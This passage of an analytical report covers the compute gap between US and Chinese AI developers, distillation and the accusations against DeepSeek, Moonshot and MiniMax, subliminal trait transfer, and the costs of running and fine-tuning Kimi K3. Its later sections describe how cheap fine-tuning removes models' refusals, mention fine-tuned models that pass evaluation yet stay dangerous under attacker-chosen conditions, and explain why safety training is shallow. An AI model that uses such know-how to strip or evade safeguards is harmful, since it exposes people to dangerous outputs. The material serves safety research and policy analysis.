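*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula and gets a similar estimate of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), or about 2.5 million processor hours, which is close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on the stronger H100. That is eleven times DeepSeek's total, mostly because Llama's design uses all 405 billion parameters for every token.

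### A tenfold gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute.

The gap between whole companies is at least as large. Epoch found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers of open models, combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Most of what AI developers spend on compute goes to experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu also spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. The comparison does not include DeepSeek or Moonshot, so "a tenth" is only a rough guide for those two.

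A smaller developer can make up for this by getting more out of each processor, but only if its larger rivals don't do the same. Let C be a developer's compute and e the capability it gets from each unit. The effective gap is then

(C_large / C_small) × (e_large / e_small)

If a new method makes everyone's compute three times as effective, a tenfold gap in effective compute stays tenfold. If it helps only the smaller developer, the gap falls to about 3.3-fold. Epoch uses this distinction to assess three ways a small developer might keep up: inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods, and training on the outputs of stronger models.

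### Inventing better methods

DeepSeek has certainly invented some. One is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1. During reinforcement learning, a developer needs to know whether an answer was better or worse than expected. The usual method estimates this with a second model, often about as large as the one it is training. With GRPO, the model answers each question several times (16 times for R1), and the algorithm compares the answers with one another. If answer i earns a reward of r_i, its advantage is

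A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely, without the developer having to run the second model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, without any worked solutions, and the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

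There is some reason to expect more such inventions from developers with little compute. They have to be efficient, and a risky idea wastes less compute if it fails, because their training runs are smaller. But testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods save more compute the larger the training run is. Large developers can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a twofold difference even after adjusting for purchasing power. Google and OpenAI produced most of the largest advances so far, including the transformer (the network design that nearly all language models use) and reasoning models.

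DeepSeek also publishes its methods. Anthropic and OpenAI could use GRPO as soon as the paper describing it came out, and a saving that everyone can use does not reduce the gap. So although better methods explain why V3 was cheap to train, they don't explain why DeepSeek would stay close to competitors that can read about those methods.

### Copying what others have shown to work

Developers who copy a method can skip the work of finding out what works. Sometimes they only need to know that a result is possible. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and from only a general description. Their version scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold's 90%, and Epoch estimates that it took about half as much computation. R1 and reasoning models from several other developers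 followed o1-preview within months.

Even a company that fully understood a new closed model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving its models in the meantime. The spending of MiniMax and Zhipu also suggests that copying another model's methods doesn't remove the need for most experiments.

The larger companies can copy too, and probably faster. Epoch repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1. Open models make copying easier because anyone can examine them. Copying is therefore a good explanation for why the followers are only months behind, but it doesn't explain well how they could take the lead with a tenth of the compute.

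### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. In the original, stricter sense, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. A company that can only use its rival's model through a service usually gets just the text, which can be enough to train a student.

DeepSeek showed this when it distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Epoch describes the students as having had access to R1's probabilities, but the R1 paper describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on written answers. The paper gives these scores on AIME 2024, on MATH-500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems) and on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions):

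| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This version scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, well below the distilled model of the same size. So a developer with a modest model gains more from a strong teacher than from extensive reinforcement learning.

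The compute that distillation saves depends heavily on which ability is measured. The smallest student scored 28.9% on AIME to GPT-4o's 9.3%, but 33.8% on GPQA Diamond to GPT-4o's 49.9%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. The evidence on broad ability is thinner and suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Epoch treats this as an upper limit on the savings from distillation, because the other methods must have contributed. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does much worse on some tests.

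Epoch concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. With a fourfold saving, a developer with a tenth of the compute would still be at a disadvantage of 2.5 to 1. That figure assumes the larger developer gains nothing from distillation, but large developers routinely distil their own models. The student model must also be large enough to hold the teacher model's knowledge. According to Nathan Lambert, building a model that reasons well across many kinds of task still takes large-scale reinforcement learning, for which a company needs its own practice tasks and processors.

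But a company that wants to be six months behind only has to reach a level that a rival has already reached, and it can read the rival's published methods and train on its model's outputs. Distillation is the most convincing of the three explanations because it mainly helps the followers.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It called distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but said these companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions.

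*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a secondary account, reports that Anthropic alleges over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Lambert suggests that an exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens, and Epoch used this figure to estimate that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens. That is more than 20 times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students, and Lambert thinks it is enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

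On the same assumption, Moonshot would have collected about 34 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.5 billion. If Anthropic's count is right, these tokens could explain much about MiniMax's models but little about DeepSeek's. All these estimates rest on Anthropic's count, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

DeepSeek's R1 paper says that the company trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. This statement covers only the base model. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train an older Qwen model, which was released before o1 and so could not have seen any reasoning model's work. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. This supports DeepSeek's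 claim that reasoning can develop without a teacher, though the score is far below R1's.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable and using Nvidia GB300 processors, which are under US export controls. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the distillation claim to a test of how far models can get in exploiting known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this kind, so if Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's outputs, it would have seen few examples of the skill.

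This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the scores are weak evidence for it. According to the same article, Kimi K3's results fit the usual lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, so they may not need a special explanation. GLM-5.2, which was not part of the accusation, scored lower still, at 24.4%. A better test would compare Kimi K3 with closed models on several equally difficult skills, only some of which the filters block. If distillation is the cause, Kimi K3 should do unusually badly only on the blocked skills.

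### Whether a student picks up its teacher's values

If Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, its models may have learned when Claude declines requests and how it talks about politics, as well as its skills. A student model learns whatever its teacher's answers show. In *Value Drifts*, for example, a model became more neutral on immigration after training on an older OpenAI model's answers. A developer can see this sort of influence in the data and filter it out.

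In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a kind of influence that survives filtering, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a student model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals with a Qwen model. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts that traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

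The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason. The teacher is a base model with slightly changed weights. If the student starts from the original weights and learns to imitate the teacher's output, even on unrelated text, each training step tends to move its weights in the direction of the same change. There is no reason for this to happen in a student that starts from different weights.

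Later experiments mostly support the condition. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student was trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked cats. The student then named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. The reverse pairing didn't work either. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the skill of counting letters in words. A Qwen student improved after training on unrelated answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at the task. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5% after that training, about what it scored without it, though it reached 80.9% when taught the task directly.

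In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a trait can pass between different models, but usually very faintly. They used very small models, most of them with 160 million parameters, and counted a run as a success if the student's preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among the successes. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

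Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, and that it depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no prompt; its starting rate was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get the effect with full fine-tuning in one of their small models. They also traced much of it to how often the teacher used each number. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, students of that model family still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference.

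A preference for owls or cats is also much narrower than a set of values. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these experiments don't show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or has just become more likely to mention the animal. For models such as Kimi, whose base model differs from Claude's, hidden transfer probably matters much less than what Claude's answers openly show. Hidden transfer matters more when a company trains a new model on the outputs of an older version with the same base, or when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on text from another version of it.

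### What could widen the gap

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and will hold millions of processors, while Chinese developers face export controls and China's own chip industry is behind. Chinese developers can rent processors abroad or buy smuggled ones, and domestic chips may catch up eventually, but Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that it may be widening. Epoch thinks the gap in capability has stayed fairly steady because the gap in compute has too, so a large change in the compute gap should change the lag.

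Closed developers could also withhold their best models or offer them only to chosen customers. Rivals would then have no outputs from those models to train on. If distillation is the rivals' main advantage, this would hurt them more than an equal loss of published research. But closed developers would lose sales, and they would have to keep the models from anyone who might pass on the answers.

AI-assisted research could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stays the same. A company with a better model and more processors can run more copies of it to write code and carry out experiments, and so build the next model sooner. In April 2026, Epoch described these gains as noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to grow within a few years. Other companies can do the same with open-weight models, which are a few months older, but they have fewer processors to run them on.

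### Why companies release weights, and why they stop

Whether a developer releases its model's weights is a business decision, and companies often change their minds about it. Training costs the same either way, and publishing the weights makes it easier for rivals to copy the work and for other firms to sell access to the model. But a company short of processors can gain users it could not serve itself, and outside researchers may improve the model for free. Some developers may care more about offering a low price than about having the best model, and Chinese models are among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that offers customers many models.

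A competitor's success can persuade a company to release open weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights and named DeepSeek as one reason. Meta has changed course more than once. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that open models protect privacy, become safer under wide scrutiny and improve through other people's work. Meta later discussed abandoning the open release of its largest Llama 4 model, and reports in early 2026 said that its next generation would be closed. By April Meta was promising to open versions of that generation "eventually". In August it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026).

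Since mid-2024, Alibaba has released the weights of most of its models and kept the best ones closed. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases. If Moonshot had also kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the measured lag of open models in November 2026 would have been longer, even though Moonshot would have been just as close to Anthropic.

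## What it costs to run and fine-tune Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is free to download, but very few people own a computer that can load it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 65 times the memory of a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes. K3 is therefore a hard test of the claim that anyone can retrain an open-weight model cheaply. The computation for retraining costs very little, but the memory, data, testing and skill cost much more.

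### Memory for running the model

K3, like DeepSeek's V3, is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts. For each token, the layer uses 16 of them plus two shared experts that always run. Moonshot stores the 896 experts in MXFP4, a format that uses four bits per weight plus an eight-bit scale for every 32 weights, or 4.25 bits per weight on average. It keeps the attention layers, the shared experts and a few other parts at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page of specifications and speed tests.

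Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, write that 49 billion of the 104 billion parameters active for each token are in the 4-bit format. That leaves about 55 billion at 16 bits, and the size of the files follows:

(2,745 × 10⁹ × 4.25 + 55 × 10⁹ × 16) / 8 ≈ 1.57 × 10¹² bytes

An Nvidia H100, a processor used for many of the models of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3's files takes twenty of them. Running the model takes more memory, because K3 also stores intermediate results for the text it is processing. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts their size at 22.9 gibibytes, or about 25 gigabytes, for a text of a million tokens. Each user with a long document needs a separate store.

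Newer processors have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has about 270 gigabytes, according to Feng and Bertoncini, so a server with eight of them has about 2.16 terabytes. They report that K3 fits on one such server and runs well on two. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide for a widely used program that serves models, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300, AMD MI350X or AMD MI355X processors, and several servers for production traffic. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, recommends 64 or more processors with fast links between them, because large groups serve the model more efficiently. Eight processors are enough to try the model, but a company needs many more to sell access at a competitive price.

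Most users will pay someone else to run K3. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input, or $0.30 for input it has recently processed, and $15 per million tokens of output. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stresses that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a discount substitute. According to Epoch AI, R1 had rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Mozilla's September comparison put the best open model at 30% of the price of Claude Fable 5, a much smaller saving than R1 had offered.

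### The computation in a fine-tuning run

The rule of six operations per active parameter per token works for fine-tuning as well as pre-training. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 10 million tokens, or about 1,900 examples of the length DeepSeek used when it distilled R1. With 50 billion active parameters, this takes 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. K3's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion active parameters, so the figure roughly doubles:

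6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for training, one H100 would need about 4.4 hours, or 2.1 hours for the model with 50 billion active parameters. LoRA takes somewhat less computation because it doesn't compute a change to every original weight.

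*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K3's predecessor was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used the same number for K3, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6.8 million hours on an H100. If it used 30 trillion, pre-training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. On these assumptions, pre-training takes between 1.5 million and 3 million times as much computation as the fine-tuning run. The ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because the number of active parameters cancels out.

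*How to run Kimi K3 locally*, a guide from Featherless, a company that hosts open models, mentions renting four AMD MI325X processors for $7,592 a month, or $2.60 per processor per hour. If an H100 rents for the same hourly price, the computation for fine-tuning K3 on 10 million tokens costs about $11. The computation for pre-training it on 15.5 trillion tokens costs about $18 million, excluding the experiments that came first.

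The $11 figure reflects a real saving for anyone who starts from Moonshot's weights, but nobody could buy the job at that price because one H100 holds only a twentieth of the model.

### Memory for training the model

Full fine-tuning takes far more memory than running the model. Feng and Bertoncini, who work for Applied Compute, a company that sells fine-tuning of K3, describe what it requires:

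| What the computer stores | Bytes per parameter | Total for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit working weights | 2 | 5.6 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 11.2 TB |
| Two running averages that guide each update | 4 | 11.2 TB |
| All of these | 10 | 28 TB |

The total matches the size they report for a saved copy of a run in progress. The working weights have to be on the processors, which takes at least 21 B300s before any training data is loaded. The rest of the total can go in the servers' ordinary memory. With about 100,000 tokens of data on each processor, a single operation in the standard training code used more than 100 gigabytes of memory. Applied Compute rewrote that operation and other parts of its software, which cut the number of processors needed for each copy of the model by about 40%.

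LoRA avoids most of this, because the computer stores the extra numbers only for the small part it trains. Spheron, which rents out processors, estimates that LoRA takes about 50% more memory than running a model and that full fine-tuning takes about four times as much. By that estimate, LoRA would need 2.3 terabytes for K3 in its 4-bit format, or nine B300s, which in practice means two servers. The estimate is a rule of thumb for models in general and isn't reliable enough to use for ordering K3 hardware.

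The part that LoRA trains is also larger than usual here. K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers, and each expert has three weight matrices of 3,584 by 3,072. At rank 16, LoRA adds 16 × (3,584 + 3,072) = 106,496 numbers for each matrix, or about 26 billion in all. That is only 1% of the model, but three times the size of a typical small model. At ten bytes each, these numbers take up another 260 gigabytes. A user can train only the attention layers instead, but the result may be worse.

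The large number of experts also spreads the training data thinly. As codepointer explains, an expert learns only from the tokens sent to it. With 16 of 896 experts in use for each token, the average expert in a layer would process about 180,000 of the 10 million tokens. A fine-tuning set that is ample for a small model could therefore leave many of K3's experts almost unchanged. Experiments would be needed to tell whether this makes K3's values harder to change, since the attention layers and shared experts still process every token.

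Renting two servers with a total of 16 processors for a day costs about $1,000 at $2.60 per processor per hour, and B300s probably cost more. The price of a short fine-tuning run on K3 is therefore mainly for having enough memory available, with computation making up about 1%.

### Buying, renting and hosted fine-tuning

Featherless compares its service with $740,000 of hardware, a sum that would rent eight processors at $2.60 an hour each for about four years. A buyer also has to pay for electricity, cooling and staff, and the hardware loses value quickly as new processors come out. Buying makes sense for an organisation that will use the machines day and night or that cannot let its data leave the building, but not for one that wants to run only a few experiments.

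A hosted fine-tuning service removes the memory problem for the customer. The best known is Tinker, from Thinking Machines, which also develops its own open models. The customer sends training data and instructions, and Thinking Machines runs the training on its own machines. *Thinking Machines*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, says that Tinker uses LoRA and lets customers download the results. LoRA suits this business because many customers can share one loaded copy of a model while each trains a separate small addition to it.

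Tinker charges by the token, with separate prices for input, generated text and training. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists training at $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, after a 10% increase in July. Training on ten million tokens costs $4.40. Huynh, whose employer Beam also sells computing, estimates that this is two to four times the cost of renting a processor directly for a small model. Tinker is better value for large mixture-of-experts models, which few customers could load on their own.

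If the training price rose in proportion to active parameters, a model like K3 would cost about $5.70 per million tokens, or $57 for the whole 10-million-token job. This is an extrapolation, not a quoted price. Thinking Machines added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 to Tinker when it opened the service to everyone in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Sacra also lists DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss among Tinker's models. Applied Compute offers full fine-tuning of K3 itself on its platform.

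Hosted services let a person with a credit card and no hardware retrain a model with a trillion parameters, which makes it much closer to true that "anyone" can do so. They also restore some of the oversight that open weights remove, because the company running the training can refuse a customer.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The low prices matter little if LoRA gives worse results than full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' favourable results of 2021 came from much smaller models and mostly simpler tasks. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, as long as the training covered all the layers, including the experts, and used a higher learning rate. LoRA did worse when the data contained more information than the added matrices could absorb. In reinforcement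 learning it matched full fine-tuning even at very low ranks, probably because a reward gives the model little information per attempt.

Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it had a commercial interest in this result, though it also described where the method fails. Removing a model's refusals or changing its opinions on a few subjects takes little data, well within what LoRA can handle. LoRA's limit matters more for teaching a whole pattern of priorities, which might take far more data.

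The two methods can also produce models that score equally on a test but differ in other ways. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, for example, the hidden animal preferences appeared only with LoRA. Someone who uses LoRA to save money may therefore get different side effects, which a test of the intended skill would not reveal.

### Data, testing and failed attempts

Getting training examples can easily cost more than training on them. If K3 writes the examples, 10 million tokens of output cost $150 at Moonshot's price, while the computation to train on them costs $11. A set of 4.3 billion tokens, as large as the one DeepSeek used to distil R1, would cost about $64,500 to generate and $4,900 to train on. Paying specialists to write examples, or even to check them, is slower and usually much more expensive.

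Evaluation adds to the cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* puts the cost of running K3 through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index once at $2,437. A careful developer would run such a test before and after fine-tuning to check whether the model had lost any ability, which would cost nearly $4,900 in total. The cost of testing values depends on the method. The method in *Value Drifts*, with 550 questions and five answers to each, would cost about $21 if K3's answers averaged 500 tokens. The 150,000 queries that Zhang and colleagues put to each model would cost about $1,100. K3 always reasons before it answers, so the actual costs would be higher.

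Even experienced engineers lose time on a model this large. During reinforcement learning, a developer alternates between letting the model attempt tasks and updating its weights. Feng and Bertoncini found that, to work faster, the program running the attempts had multiplied two sets of weights together when it first loaded K3 and saved the product. The saved product was out of date after each update, and it corrupted the model's output without any warning. Saving the state of a run to disk also took 75 to 90 minutes at the usual speed, because it came to 28 terabytes.

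Less specialised users can fail before they start training. One user described on Hugging Face an attempt to serve K3 with vLLM on Nvidia's H200 processors. Going from 16 processors to 32 should have halved the memory used on each, but it fell only from 130 gigabytes to 127, apparently because the software copied a large part of the model onto every processor. The remaining memory had room for about 22,000 tokens of text, compared with the million that K3 can handle. A setting recommended for that generation of processors worked only on the next one. Another program loaded the same files in about 103 gigabytes per processor, so the model was not at fault. At $2.60 an hour each, 32 processors cost about $2,000 a day.

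A team that needs ten tries to get the data right for changing K3's values pays for the servers and most of the testing ten times. The total might be tens of thousands of dollars, plus salaries. That is cheap for a company and a tiny fraction of the cost of pre-training, but far more than $11.

### One graphics card, a small firm and a state

Mozilla's figures for smaller hardware give a rough idea of the capability each budget buys, with 52.6 points on the Artificial Analysis index for one server and 40 for one processor. A single processor can still be expensive. Inkling-Small, a Thinking Machines model mentioned by Tom's Hardware, fits on one B300 but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, far more than any gaming card has.

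Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Small models seem to have kept improving since then. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes a model with 36 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active. Stored at 4.25 bits per weight, it would take up about 19 gigabytes and fit on a 24-gigabyte card. In its developers' tests, it performed about as well as models with eight times as many active parameters, and it beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model about 15 times larger, on a test of command-line work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did better on long documents and factual accuracy. These results do not include the comparison with the previous year's best models that would be needed to update Epoch's estimate.

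Fine-tuning this model with LoRA would take about 29 gigabytes by Spheron's rule, which is more than the same card has. The card could fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format with memory left over. So a person at home can retrain a fairly weak model for the price of electricity, or a much stronger one through a hosted service, but cannot retrain K3 at home.

A small firm can rent the processors it needs. Featherless says that four processors it rents out for $7,592 a month ran GLM-5.2 on work that would have cost about $150,000 a month with Claude Opus, though Featherless is selling the service and presumably chose a favourable example. The firm could also fine-tune K3 for the sums above, subject to Moonshot's custom licence, but running the modified model would then cost more than the fine-tuning. Moonshot keeps its price per token low by running the original K3 for many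 customers at once. The firm would have to run its modified version for itself alone, at about $15,000 a month for eight processors, or find a host willing to load its LoRA files alongside those of other customers.

A state can afford all of these sums, and can even afford to pre-train its own model. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 519 billion parameters that a Korean team built in about four months, as part of a government programme for national AI models. Its successor, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says it was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that is 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.2 million hours on an H100, which would cost about $3 million at the same rental price. Experiments, data and staff would add much more.

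A.X K2's developers say they want to reduce Korea's reliance on foreign proprietary systems and to build a model that understands Korean language and culture. A government with those aims could fine-tune K3 for a small fraction of the cost of pre-training its own model, and it would start from a stronger model. But it would depend on fine-tuning to change whatever Moonshot had put into K3, whereas pre-training would let it choose the data from the beginning.

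## Kimi K2.5 and the price of removing refusals

Removing refusals is the least ambitious and cheapest of the three possible goals of retraining. In April 2026, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* reported that one expert had removed nearly all refusals from the model, which Moonshot had released in January. The work took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing. On standard tests of dangerous or illegal requests, the model's refusal rate fell from 100% to 5%.

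At the $2.60 per processor-hour used earlier for K3, $500 buys about 190 processor-hours. If the expert's time was worth more than $50 an hour, it cost more than the processors did, which would make skill the scarcer input. The price also excludes the years the expert took to acquire that skill.

### Earlier removals

Researchers had done much the same to weaker models in 2023, so the result was not a surprise. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten examples made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. The fine-tuning was done through OpenAI's own service and cost less than $0.20. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), published later the same month, showed that a single processor was enough to undo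 the safety training of what had been the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it.

| Model | Access | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Developer's fine-tuning service | Under $0.20 | Complied with nearly any harmful instruction |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B (2023) | Downloaded weights | Under $200 | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% on a test of 783 requests |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Downloaded weights | Under $500 and about ten hours | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% on standard harm tests |

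The three costs don't cover the same things, and the tests differ, so the table can only be used to compare orders of magnitude. Still, the price barely rose between Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5, from a series with a trillion. One reason is that Llama 2 uses all its parameters for every token, while Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion. Each token of training therefore takes less computation on Kimi K2, though the larger model needs more memory.

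Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on ordinary, harmless instruction data, both complied with more harmful requests afterwards, though the effect was smaller than when the researchers weakened refusals deliberately. They suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for caution. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren could make it less safe for them, and would not find out unless it repeated the safety tests.

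### What providers of closed fine-tuning have changed

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, concluded that bypassing safeguards was as easy and cheap for closed models as for open ones, and advised policymakers to worry less about the distinction. This was a fair reading of the 2023 results, but providers of closed models have since added checks that nobody can impose on a downloaded model.

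OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illicit acts, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the customer from deploying the model. On its Azure service, Microsoft screens the data before training, then simulates conversations with the finished model and measures how often its answers are harmful.

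These checks make an attack harder but probably don't rule one out. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that training data can look entirely harmless, and that a model can behave well in evaluation and still be dangerous under conditions only the attacker knows. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, are therefore too confident when they call an attack through a fine-tuning service detectable. They are right that a provider that discovers the attack can undo it by switching off the altered model.

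OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning. From 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and from 2 July it turned away those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs. Eight days later, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and its mini version, along with customers' fine-tuned copies. OpenAI does not present the closure as a safety measure, and the service was already well behind the frontier when the closure began, because it offered supervised fine-tuning only for the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025.

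The two kinds of access have diverged since 2023, and a customer who wants to retrain a 2026 model will mostly have to use open weights.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Developers add refusals late, during post-training, but this alone doesn't explain why refusals are fragile. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers the best-known explanation, arguing that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

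On a test of 330 harmful requests, a small Llama 2 chat model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pre-training data contains many refusals, so a base model given the start of a refusal continues it. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

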